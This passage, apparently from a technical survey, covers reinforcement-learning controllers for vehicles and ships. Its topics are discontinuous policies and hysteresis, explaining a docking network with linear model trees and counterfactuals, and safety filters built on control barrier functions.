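A bisection search would find the failure quickly. An engineer could take one start from which the car passes on the left and another, 1 m away, from which it passes on the right, then simulate the start halfway between them. If the car gets past, the engineer keeps the half where the car still passes on different sides from the two ends, and repeats the test. The failing band always lies between the two ends, so the search finds a 5 mm band in at most eight simulations. If the interval keeps shrinking without a crash, the policy is probably discontinuous.

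### Real-valued commands that can jump

MUPO replaces the single Gaussian over commands with a mixture of two. For each state, the network outputs the mean and spread of each Gaussian and the probability of choosing it. At test time, the controller uses the mean of the more probable Gaussian.

Suppose the two means are 0.3 rad (left) and −0.3 rad (right). One centimetre left of the middle, their probabilities might be 51 and 49 per cent, so the car steers at 0.3 rad. One centimetre right of the middle, the probabilities swap and the car steers at −0.3 rad. The network's outputs have changed only slightly, but the command has jumped by 0.6 rad. Averaging the two Gaussians would give about 0.006 rad in the first case, which would steer the car almost straight at the obstacle. MUPO's actions are still continuous, since either mean can be any real number within the limits, but its policy is discontinuous.

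MUPO's training keeps both options available in two ways. Algorithms such as SAC fit the policy to the critic's preferences with an error measure that tends to make the policy settle on one good option and ignore the others. MUPO adds the reverse measure, which penalises the policy for leaving out a good option, and reduces the weight of this penalty to zero during training. It also limits how steeply the network's outputs can change, because a single Gaussian could otherwise approximate the jump with a very steep slope, which would still leave a narrow band of states where it fails.

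Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of Gaussians cannot represent every distribution. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a command over several passes through a network, are more flexible, but finding their most probable command takes a lot of computation. *Real-Time Generative Policy via Langevin-Guided Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses flow matching, which is related to diffusion but faster.

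A policy that can pass an obstacle on either side, and picks one at random, must also keep to the side it picked. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a diffusion policy trained to imitate driving could express conflicting left and right decisions but could also be inconsistent on complex city drives.

In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies often do not need action distributions with several peaks. They replaced the final layer of two large policies with a single Gaussian. On 50 simulated household tasks, the success rate fell only from 58.2 to 57.6 per cent for one policy and from 23.1 to 21.9 per cent for the other. The robots could still move objects in a different order on repeated runs from the same start, because early random differences led to different later states. But these success rates would barely change if a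 policy failed from one start in 700, so the result does not conflict with the theorem.

### When a sensor error flips the choice

The ability to jump has a cost. A policy that changes its steering by at most 0.3 rad per metre responds to a sensor error of 0.02 m with a change of at most

$$0.3\times0.02=0.006\ \text{rad}$$

or about a third of a degree. With a left-or-right choice, the same error can flip the command from −0.3 to 0.3 rad. If the error keeps changing sign, the command may keep flipping, and the car drives into the obstacle while switching between two manoeuvres that would each have avoided it.

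de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, demonstrated this with a simulated vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and has five sideways commands (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). They trained a DQN to pass an obstacle and then added errors of size 0.1 to the measured sideways position. From starts at 0.15 and −0.15 the vehicle passed safely on different sides, but from 0 it crashed.

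Continuous actions do not prevent the problem. In their other example, a PPO policy moves a point around a circle to a target, with any real-valued speed between −1 and 1. From the position opposite the target, clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good. The policy's mean action is a continuous function, but near that position it switches direction over such a short distance that a small error reverses it. With errors of size 0.1, the point stayed near its start. A more gradual switch would reduce this sensitivity but widen the band of starting positions from which the policy moves the point too slowly.

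Training for general robustness only partly helps. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added a safety margin to a DQN that avoids pedestrians, which reduced collisions under sensor errors. In *MultiHyRL* (2024), de Priester, Bell and colleagues argue that such methods cannot rule out the flipping, because a policy without memory decides afresh at every step.

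### Hysteresis

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, keeping the current choice until there is clear evidence against it. For example, a car that has chosen the left could switch only when its measured position is more than 5 cm right of the middle, and a car that has chosen the right only when it is more than 5 cm left. If measurements are off by at most 2 cm, a car that has just switched to the right is actually at least 3 cm right of the middle. To switch back, it would have to get at least 3 cm left of the middle, but it is now steering right.

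de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw build this into a learned controller in four steps:

1. Train a policy in the usual way and search for the critical states, from which a tiny change sends the vehicle in the opposite direction.
2. Divide the states into two regions that meet at the critical states, then extend each region across the boundary so that they overlap.
3. Train a separate policy for each region, starting from the first one. Each policy now has only one way round, so it doesn't have to learn a jump.
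4. Store which policy is in use, and switch only when the vehicle leaves that policy's region.

With the same sensor errors as before, the vehicle passed the obstacle and the point on the circle reached its target from every start they tried. They require the overlap to be wider than the error. That seems too weak if errors can have either sign, because two readings of the same position can then differ by twice the error. For the obstacle, they estimate an overlap of at least 0.11, which exceeds the error of 0.1, but a guarantee that covers errors of either sign would need an overlap of more than 0.2.

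*MultiHyRL* applies the method to simulated vehicles among eight or ten obstacles, spaced so that only one is in view at a time. The ordinary PPO policy, which controls speed and turning, got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starts even without sensor errors. De Priester and colleagues attribute this to the policy's continuity, which supports Zou and colleagues' argument from a separate set of experiments. With sensor errors, the policy failed from many more starts. The version with hysteresis reached the target from every start and at every error level tested, though its routes were often slightly longer.

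These results come from simulation, whereas some hand-designed controllers have proven guarantees. In *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019) present a controller that switches between heading for the goal and following the obstacle's boundary, with a hysteresis region between the two modes. They prove that the vehicle avoids a spherical obstacle and reaches the goal. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for several obstacles.

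A minimum holding time is an alternative to an overlap. Sontag suggests keeping each choice until the vehicle is certain to be clear of the critical point. A robot travelling at 0.3 m/s and 0.3 rad off its original direction moves sideways by about 4.4 cm in half a second, which is enough to exceed errors of up to 2 cm. But the robot can't react to a new obstacle during that half-second.

*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies hysteresis to the cost of a route instead of the vehicle's position. In simulation, a vehicle drives among moving obstacles, and a trained network proposes which side to pass on for up to four of them. An optimiser then plans real-valued accelerations and turning commands for both the proposed sides and the previous ones. The controller keeps the previous sides unless the new plan's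 cost is lower by more than 20 per cent of the average of the two costs. If the old plan's cost is 11, the controller keeps it when the new plan's cost is 10 but switches when it is 8.

The network learned by imitating a slower controller that plans for all 16 combinations of sides. In 100 simulated runs, it achieved 93 per cent of that controller's success rate. Each decision took 18.6 ms on one processor thread, compared with the controller's 35.5 ms on sixteen. Simpler networks that processed each obstacle separately did worse. When a neighbouring obstacle closed the selected gap, these networks never changed sides, and the vehicle got stuck.

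## Docking a ship: explaining five control signals at once

An engineer who wants to know why a discrete-action agent gave a particular command can start by comparing the commands' scores. This addresses the choice more directly than the method SkyDreamer's developers used, which was to decode an internal state. A ship-control network that outputs five real numbers at once has no such list of scores, and researchers in Trondheim have spent several years working out what to use instead.

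### Comparing two scores

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) gives an example from the CARLA driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent picks one of nine commands, which combine left, straight or right steering with throttle, coasting or braking. It uses Q-learning with a table of scores instead of a neural network. In one state the agent chooses to brake and steer left, and a passenger might ask why it doesn't drive straight on with the throttle open. Braking and steering left scores 6.14 points higher. The agent loses 100 points for leaving the road and earns one for each metre of progress, so the difference is worth roughly 6 m of progress.

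Scores can also be misleading. On the full driving task, the median gap between the two best commands was only 0.009, so many choices were nearly arbitrary. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions in detail. In four, two commands tied exactly and the agent took whichever came first in the list. In five, training had never updated the preferred command's score, so the score reflected no experience of using that command. A deep Q-network has a similar weakness because it outputs a score for every command, even those rarely tried in similar states.

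A finite list of commands also makes the policy easier to imitate. VIPER, a method from 2018, extracts a decision tree from a trained DQN, as Kaptein (2025) recounts in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments*. VIPER runs the network, records the command it chooses in each state, and fits a tree that sorts states by command. It then lets the tree choose the commands, records what the network would have chosen in the states the tree reaches, and fits the tree again. The fit gives more weight to states where the best and worst commands have very different scores, because a mistake there is more serious. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, study trees that imitate the scores as well as the choice they lead to, so a reader can see how an alternative command would have scored.

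### No score for the alternative

The ship's network was trained with PPO, whose critic scores only states, so it cannot be used to compare two commands. The actor assigns a probability density to every command, but with a Gaussian the density depends only on how far the command is from the mean. Two commands equally far above and below the mean get the same density, even if one would stop the ship and the other would drive it into the quay.

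The critics in DDPG, TD3 and SAC estimate the value of a command in a given state, but their estimate for full reverse thrust would be unreliable if the actor had rarely tried it in that state.

The person asking also has to name a specific alternative that would noticeably change the ship's movement. Changing a thruster's force from 16 to 17 kN hardly affects it, and "why not reverse?" leaves the amount of reverse thrust unspecified.

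### The ship and its controls

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, set out to explain a network that steers a simulated ship to its berth from up to 400 m away. The simulator models Trondheim harbour. The ship has three thrusters:

- Two *azimuth thrusters* at the stern can swivel. Each takes a force between −70 and 100 kN and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees.
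- One *tunnel thruster* at the bow pushes sideways with a force between −50 and 50 kN.

With only 11 levels for each of these five commands, a deep Q-network would need 11⁵ = 161,051 outputs to score every combination.

The network has nine inputs: the forward and sideways distances to the berth, the heading error, the forward, sideways and turning speeds, the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and a flag for contact with an obstacle. The network has two hidden layers of 400 ReLU units and a tanh on each output. Training took about 6 million steps.

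### A formula for each region

Gjærum and colleagues imitate this network with a *linear model tree*. Like an ordinary decision tree, it asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input, such as whether the ship is less than 25 m from the berth. But each leaf holds a linear formula for every command instead of a fixed value:

$$y=\sum_f a_f x_f + C$$

Here x_f is the value of input f, a_f is its weight and C is a constant. This form suits the network quite well, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear up to the final tanh. However, the network can have an enormous number of pieces with slanted boundaries, while the tree has only a few hundred box-shaped regions.

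An algorithm builds the tree from recorded states and the network's commands. At each step it tries a grid of possible questions, keeps the one that most improves the fit, and fits new formulas on both sides by linear regression. The tree can grow deeper where the ship's behaviour is complicated, such as near the berth. Because the algorithm chooses each question by its immediate improvement to the fit, it can miss one that helps little at first but makes a very good question possible later. The team also let the first tree steer and collected extra data from the runs it failed.

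A later study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021), required the tree to test position and heading first, then obstacles, then speeds. This cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds and gave smaller, more accurate trees.

| Tree | Depth of leaves | Average error, as a share of each command's range |
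|---|---|---|
| 681 leaves, first study | 5 to 15 | 7.6 to 9.3% |
| 467 leaves, unordered | 3 to 16 | 3.8 to 7.8% |
| 100 leaves, ordered | 3 to 11 | 1.8 to 2.7% |
| 312 leaves, ordered | 3 to 12 | 1.3 to 2.2% |

Even the 100-leaf tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole, but they can follow a single decision through at most 11 questions to a short formula.

### Can the trees dock the ship?

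In normal use the network steers and the tree runs alongside it. Letting the tree steer is a demanding test of how well it imitates the network, because small errors can add up over hundreds of steps. The 681-leaf tree failed about 3 per cent more often than the network, counting any contact with the harbour as a failure. In many of the runs where only the tree failed, its path was very similar to the network's.

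For the later trees, Gjærum and colleagues show individual runs instead of a success rate. From one difficult starting position, the ship must reverse and then straighten up. According to the text, the 100-leaf and 312-leaf trees completed this run, but the figure caption lists both as failures. The network did better than the trees overall, so the team did not replace it.

The average errors also hide some large ones. For one azimuth thruster, the 312-leaf tree's force was off by 3.6 kN on average, but the standard deviation of the error was 7.8 kN, about 2.2 times the average. If the errors followed a bell curve, that ratio would be only about 1.25. The tree must therefore be very accurate most of the time and much less accurate occasionally, and its explanations are least reliable when its errors are large.

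The first tree differed most from the network in runs that the network failed, so it is least informative about the cause of those failures, which is what an accident investigator would need to know. The disagreement might still be useful as a warning, and Gjærum and colleagues suggest using it to alert a supervisor.

### From a formula to an attribution

An invented leaf shows how the attributions work. Suppose the ship is 20 m from the berth, moving forward at 1.5 m/s, with a heading error of 10 degrees. To keep the example short, the leaf uses only these three inputs. The force on each azimuth thruster is the distance minus 30 times the speed plus 10:

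$$20-30\times1.5+10=-15\ \text{kN}$$

The thruster therefore pushes backwards to slow the ship. The next table breaks down all five commands in the same way.

| Command | From distance | From speed | From heading error | Constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left azimuth force | +20 | −45 | 0 | +10 | −15 kN |
| Left azimuth angle | 0 | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30° |
| Right azimuth force | +20 | −45 | 0 | +10 | −15 kN |
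| Right azimuth angle | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | −30° |
| Tunnel force | +4 | 0 | +12 | 0 | +16 kN |

Gjærum and colleagues convert each contribution into a share of the total, ignoring signs in the denominator:

$$I_f=\frac{a_f x_f}{\sum_j |a_j x_j|}$$

For either azimuth force, the denominator is 20 + 45 = 65, so distance has a share of 31 per cent and speed has −69 per cent. The minus sign means that speed pushed the command towards reverse.

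The formula omits the constant, so if a leaf gives the same command everywhere in its region, all the weights are zero and there is no attribution. The formula also omits the questions that led to the leaf. For example, the ship may be braking mainly because it is less than 25 m from the berth, which sent it to this leaf instead of one for open water, but none of the shares would show this.

Multiplying each weight by its input avoids the problem of units, since changing metres to feet changes both and leaves the product the same. But it makes zero the reference for every input. In one docking run, the tree assigned most of the importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle once the ship had reached the berth. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those inputs were among the ones changing most, but the formula does not measure change. At the berth, the distance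 to the berth and the heading error are close to zero, so their shares almost vanish whatever their weights. The quay may be off to one side, so its direction can be far from zero. At least part of the result probably comes from using zero as the reference.

Near the berth, the quay is both the destination and the nearest obstacle, so the distances to destination and obstacle tend to rise and fall together. This makes it hard to separate their effects with linear regression. The regression might give nearly all the weight to one distance or divide it between them, which would barely change the predicted commands but would greatly change the explanation.

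### How the cost compares with SHAP

The best-known alternative is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), based on the Shapley values from the first section. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas apply it to a wheeled robot trained with SAC. SHAP's scores add up to the network's output, and an input's score should not fall if a revised model relies on it more.

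Computing exact Shapley values is slow because the effect of one input can depend on which others have already changed. The docking network's nine inputs have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of changed and unchanged values. With 100 reference states, each explanation takes 51,200 passes through a network of about 166,000 weights, or roughly 8 billion multiplications. Practical versions of SHAP reduce the number of passes by sampling. A leaf of the tree needs only a few dozen multiplications, because each input's contribution to a linear formula is the same whatever order the inputs change in.

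The first docking study describes SHAP as very computationally demanding but reports no running time for it, so the size of the speed advantage over SHAP is unclear. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied SHAP, linear model trees and LIME to the docking agent. LIME fits a simple model around one state at a time. The thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* found that, for a ship following a set path, the trees' attributions appeared comparable to SHAP's.

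SHAP also changes inputs separately, which can produce impossible states, such as a ship in open water, 200 m from the berth, but 2 m from the quay wall. The network's commands for such states reveal little about how it behaves in the harbour. The trees avoid this problem because they learn from recorded runs, but their explanations describe the trees, which only approximate the network.

### Five attributions for one movement

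The attribution for each command in the invented leaf is correct for that command's formula, but the attributions are misleading when read together. The heading error accounts for 100 per cent of both azimuth angles, which suggests that the azimuth thrusters are turning the ship.

They are not. Both push backwards with 15 kN, one angled at 30 degrees and the other at −30, so their sideways forces cancel. If they sit symmetrically at the stern, their turning effects cancel too. What remains is a backward force of

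$$2\times15\times\cos30^\circ\approx26\ \text{kN}$$

compared with 30 kN if both pointed straight. The heading error's only effect through the two angles is therefore to weaken the braking by 4 kN. All the turning comes from the tunnel thruster.

Gjærum and colleagues recognise this problem. A thruster's angle has no effect when the thruster produces no force, and many combinations of forces and angles move the ship in the same way. A policy that commanded the total force and turning moment directly would be easier to explain, but it would have less freedom to find new manoeuvres.

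The difficulty comes more from coupled controls than from continuous actions. If the ship chose from 161,051 joint commands, an engineer could attribute the score of a whole command without splitting it into five parts. A discrete policy that chose each of the five levels separately would have the same problem as the tree. With continuous controls, an engineer could attribute the total forces and moment instead of the commands. However, these totals depend on products of forces with sines and cosines of angles, so the leaf's linear formula would no longer give the attributions directly.

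### Displays for developers and operators

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* proposes two displays, one for developers, who can study a failed run for hours, and one for ship operators, who may have only seconds to decide whether to take over.

The developer's display plots every attribution, input and command over the whole run. Shading shows where the tree's commands differ from the network's, so a developer can see when to distrust the explanation.

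The operator's display shows the ship in the harbour with its thruster commands, the total force and the turning moment. It reduces the attributions to four bars, for distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. To compute them, Gjærum and colleagues add up the sizes of each input's shares over the five commands, then combine related inputs. A long bar for speed means that speed had a large influence on the commands, not that the ship is going fast, though an operator in a hurry could easily read it that way.

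With the invented leaf, the sums are 0.87 for distance, 1.38 for speed and 2.75 for heading, so heading gets 55 per cent of the total. Most of that comes from the two azimuth angles, which hardly affect the ship's movement. The method gives each command the same weight, so even the angle of an idle thruster contributes a fifth of the total. Weighting each command by its effect on the total force and moment would probably give a more useful display.

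Nobody tested either display on its intended users in these studies. Gjærum and colleagues say users should evaluate how quickly the displays convey information and how they affect trust. The operator's display might make people slower to intervene, or more confident in the network than its record justifies.

### What would have changed the command

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a situation in which the controller would have acted differently. In the invented leaf, the azimuth thrusters would stop braking if the ship were moving at 1.0 m/s instead of 1.5. The formula would also give zero if the ship were 35 m from the berth instead of 20. But if the leaf covers only distances below 25 m, its formula does not apply at 35 m, and the search has to continue in another leaf.

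Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, automate this in three steps:

1. List the tree's leaves, starting with the current one and then those nearest to it in the tree.
2. In each of the nearest leaves, search for a state that differs little from the present one but gives a very different command.
3. Run the original network on that state and report the network's command instead of the tree's.

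The last step ensures that the explanation is true of the network, so a poor tree can make a counterfactual unhelpful but not false. An explanation for the ship, using a tree of 312 leaves, took 0.036 seconds on average on a laptop processor, which is fast enough for use during docking.

The method may not find the smallest change, because two states on either side of the tree's first split may be only centimetres apart but end up in leaves at opposite ends of the list.

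The search also has to balance a small change in the state against a large change in the command. Leaving aside a preference for changing few inputs, it minimises

$$|x-x'|-(y-y')^2$$

where x′ and y′ are the alternative state and command. Suppose a command changes by 2 units for each unit of a single input. A change of δ in the input then costs δ − 4δ², which is 0.06 for a change of 0.1, −0.5 for 0.5 and −3 for 1. Beyond a certain point, larger changes always do better, so the search runs to the edge of the leaf. The size of the "different" command then depends on where the tree happens to have its boundaries, which means little to a ship's operator.

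A person can avoid this by asking for a particular command. The search then looks for a small change that brings the command as close as possible to the requested one. (The printed formula subtracts the distance to the requested command, which would reward the opposite, so the sign is presumably a mistake.)

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) instead looks for a change to the input that brings the command within chosen bounds. For the ship, someone could ask what would make the tunnel thruster push with less than 5 kN. This suits continuous actions better, because people rarely care about an exact value. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate inputs and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

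Some counterfactuals are physically impossible. Gjærum and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated pendulum whose inputs include the horizontal and vertical position of its tip. Changing only one of these usually moves the tip off the circle it has to follow. Replacing the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle solved the problem. The problem is harder to solve for the ship, because moving away from the berth also changes the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle in a way that depends on the harbour's shape. An engineer could add these relationships as constraints if they are known, but the search would take longer. The team left open how much counterfactuals help people understand the controller.

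### Trees that steer

If a tree controls the vehicle directly, its formulas are the policy, so there is no need to check how well it imitates a network. Such a tree is hard to train because its yes-or-no questions do not respond smoothly to small changes, so the usual gradient methods cannot adjust them. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier attempts that rebuilt the whole tree for each batch of data, an inefficient method that might never settle on a good policy.

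Kaptein extends a newer method, decision tree policy optimisation, to continuous actions. Like PPO, it computes how the commands should change, and then it fits a regression tree to the improved commands. Each leaf holds an average command and a standard deviation for exploration. After training, the controller uses only the average.

On a simulated pendulum with a single motor, this performed about as well as a neural network trained with a variant of PPO, though it needed more computation. Kaptein also tried dividing the motor's range into 2 to 64 levels, with at most 16 leaves in the tree. More levels did not always help, which is unsurprising because a tree with 16 leaves can use at most 16 different commands.

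The actions in Kaptein's tree are continuous, since training can set each leaf's command to any value in the range. In the finished policy, though, the command jumps whenever the pendulum's state crosses from one leaf to another. The command is constant within a leaf, so a closed-loop proof doesn't have to account for how it varies with the state there, but it does have to branch at every boundary.

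*Discretizing Continuous Action Spaces for Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Kuil, 2025) looks for the best possible tree of a given depth, using an algorithm called Broccoli. The algorithm needs a finite list of commands. It searches all the trees, skipping questions that would not change the simulated run. With P possible questions, A commands and n questions in the tree, the number of trees grows as

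$$P^{\,n}A^{\,n+1}$$

A tree with three questions has four leaves, each assigned a command, so doubling the list of commands multiplies the search by 16. If each of the ship's five control signals had only five levels, there would be 3,125 joint commands and about 10¹⁴ ways to assign them to the four leaves. To keep the list short, van der Kuil takes commands from smaller trees that performed well, or from a controller trained with TD3, and reports better trees as a result. Neither thesis tests a vehicle with several coupled control signals, so their results provide little evidence about whether a readable tree could dock the ship.

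### Tracing a choice to past mistakes

All these explanations start from the finished policy. Irfan and colleagues instead trace a choice back to the agent's collisions, road departures and smaller errors during training. They log every update to the score table, remove some of these bad experiences, and replay the rest in the original order.

In the junction example, the agent preferred braking and steering left over driving straight on by 6.14 points. In training episode 435, it had been in the same state, driven straight on with the throttle open, and left the road. Without that experience, driving straight on was ahead by 1.49 points. Keeping the experience but removing its penalty left braking and steering left ahead by 0.48. The penalty therefore shifted the preference by 5.66 points, and the rest of the experience, including the fact that it ended the episode, shifted it by 1.97.

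They repeated this for the 47 decisions, each made shortly before a crash or other failure by an agent whose log lacked either the bad experiences or their penalties. Editing a small group of experiences made the original agent choose the failing agent's command in 46 cases, and a single experience was enough in 25 of those. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. Removing ordinary experiences of the alternative command changed it in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so past mistakes do not always fully explain the choice.

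The effect on driving was large in some tasks. On the full route, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starts, while the agents with edited logs never reached it. But the bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates in that part of training, and Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing an equal number of ordinary updates. They also trained each stage only once.

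The replay is exact because each update changes one entry in a table. In a neural network, one update shifts the outputs for many states, and removing it would affect everything the network learned afterwards. Continuous actions add another problem because a ship's controller almost never repeats the same five numbers. Someone would have to decide how similar two commands must be before a mistake with one can explain why the controller later avoided the other.

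## Blocking unsafe commands while the vehicle runs

An *action filter*, also called a "shield", checks each command before it reaches the vehicle and changes any that could lead to an accident. The network can be any size because the safety proof covers the filter and the vehicle, not the network's weights. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sorted 47 earlier studies by which of three kinds of filter they used, then tested all three on the same tasks with both discrete and continuous actions.

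### Three filters on one brake

The car from the first section can brake at 0 to 8 m/s² and receives a new command every tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop under full braking. Suppose the obstacle is 26.37 m away, which leaves 1.37 m to spare. If the car coasts for the next tenth of a second, it covers 2 m, and even full braking afterwards won't stop it in time. To be able to stop before the obstacle, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more during that tenth of a second, but the policy's command is 1 m/s².

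- *Replacement* discards the unsafe command and substitutes a safe one. The substitute can come from a fallback controller, here full braking at 8 m/s², or from a random draw among the safe commands.
- *Projection* applies the safe command nearest to the request, which is 2.5 m/s².
- *Masking* lets the policy choose only among safe commands.

For a continuous brake, Krasowski and colleagues mask by rescaling the whole range onto its safe part:

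$$\tilde a=(a-0)\,\frac{8-2.5}{8-0}+2.5$$

A request for 1 m/s² becomes about 3.19 m/s². The formula is stated for safe ranges that have the same centre as the full range. This safe range has a different centre, but the result is still safe because the formula maps 0 to 2.5 and 8 to 8.

If the car has only the commands 0, 4 and 8, masking deletes 0. A policy that gave the three commands probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would then choose 4 with a probability of 75 per cent and 8 with a probability of 25 per cent.

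Every one of these commands keeps the car safe for now, but they leave it in different positions.

| Filter | Braking applied | Distance to spare afterwards | Least safe braking at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | 8 m/s² | 1.37 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| Projection | 2.5 m/s² | 0 m | 8 m/s² |
| Masking by rescaling | 3.19 m/s² | 0.17 m | 7.3 m/s² |
| Masking the list, policy picks 4 | 4 m/s² | 0.38 m | 6.4 m/s² |

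Projecting an unsafe request onto the edge of the safe set leaves no margin, so the car has exactly one safe command left. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe requests in a row quickly shrank the set of safe commands, and small numerical errors could then leave the projection with no solution. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe set instead.

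The filters also affect exploration. If 30 per cent of a Gaussian policy's draws fall below 2.5 m/s², projection replaces all of them with exactly 2.5 m/s², while random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. Rescaling keeps the shape of the distribution but also changes safe requests, so a request for 5 m/s² becomes 5.94 m/s².

### Checking a list or computing a set

All three filters must test whether a command is safe. The usual test over-approximates the set of states the vehicle can reach with that command and accepts the command if this whole over-approximation lies in a *control invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some command keeps the vehicle inside the set.

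With a finite list of commands, the filter runs this test once per command. The car needs three tests, but the docking ship needs 161,051 if each control has 11 levels.

With continuous actions, the filter can still test the one command that the policy requested. Replacing an unsafe command with a fixed fallback requires only this test, so it takes the least computation. Projection and masking require more, because no filter can test infinitely many commands one at a time. Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest safe command. Masking computes the safe set itself, usually by another optimisation. For a single brake, this means finding one number. When several commands interact, as a drone's thrusts do, the safe set can have slanted sides, and a box that fits inside it may leave out most of the safe commands.

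A discrete agent's list of commands may not contain a safe one. For example, a car limited to 0, 2 and 4 m/s² cannot respond safely when it needs 5 m/s². In the benchmark, the fallback controller for discrete agents could issue commands that were not on the agent's list.

### Control barrier functions

A common way to write the safety condition for projection is a *control barrier function*, a function h(s) that is positive when the vehicle is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. For the car, the spare distance under full braking will do:

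$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{16}$$

Suppose the state changes according to ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a, as in the derivation of two-level control. The condition is

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would require the margin to keep growing, so this is presumably a misprint.)

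With α(h) = κh, the car's condition becomes

$$-v+\frac{v\,a}{8}\ge-\kappa h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\ge 8\Big(1-\frac{\kappa h}{v}\Big)$$

At 20 m/s with 1.37 m to spare, κ = 10 per second requires braking of at least about 2.5 m/s², in line with the earlier calculation. A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier. At the same speed, it starts to require braking when 2 m are left to spare with κ = 10, and when 20 m are left with κ = 1. The condition must be met at every moment, so a controller that keeps each command fixed for a while needs some extra margin.

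The filter then solves

$$\min_{a}\ (a-a_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above and } 0\le a\le 8$$

This is a *quadratic program*, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear in a. Standard software solves such problems quickly even with many commands. If the command enters the vehicle's equations nonlinearly, the problem is no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve.

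Finding h is the hard part, especially around moving obstacles. Engineers can train a network to serve as h, but Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden of verification instead of removing it, since someone then has to prove that the learned function meets the condition everywhere. (Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles towards a target, raise the same problem.)

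A filter based on model predictive control does not need h. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that starts close to the policy's command and brings the vehicle to a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the filter finds none, the vehicle continues with the previous plan, which still leads to that set.

### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor has two commands and six state variables, and is subject to random disturbances. They trained TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions, and DQN and a discrete-action version of PPO, ten times each. For each task they computed one set of safe states and used it in every filter.

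No filter allowed any violations. On the pendulum task, most methods ended with almost the same reward. The quadrotor results below are averages over 30 test episodes, and rewards closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps on which the filter changed the command, and masking has no comparable figure.

| Algorithm | Actions | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
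| PPO | Continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| TD3 | Continuous | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| PPO | Discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| DQN | Discrete | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

Replacement performed best on average, as Krasowski and colleagues conclude, but the ranking depends on the algorithm. Masking did best with TD3, and projection beat random replacement with continuous PPO. Projection consistently intervened more often than random replacement. With SAC, it changed 52 per cent of commands, compared with 5 per cent for random replacement.

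The discrete agents mostly scored higher, but this is little evidence about the filters, because discrete PPO also did better without one. Unfiltered, it scored −0.11 and had no violations in the test episodes, while continuous PPO scored −0.86 with a violation rate of 94 per cent. Learning to control the quadrotor in the 200,000 training steps available was probably easier with a short list of actions.

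Training also depends on which command the algorithm records after an intervention. Suppose the policy outputs 1 m/s², the filter applies 8, and the reward is based on 8. Recording 8 is accurate, but PPO assumes that the recorded commands came from its current policy. On the pendulum, continuous PPO with projection scored −0.06 when it recorded the policy's original commands and −1.14 when it recorded the applied ones. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each intervention usually helped. With random replacement on the quadrotor, the penalty raised continuous PPO's score from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut interventions from 23 to 10 per cent of steps.

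The study gives growth rates for computation but no running times. The computation needed for a ready-made fallback does not depend on the number of commands. For discrete masking, it grows linearly with the length of the command list, and for a quadratic program, it grows polynomially.

### Ships that have to give way

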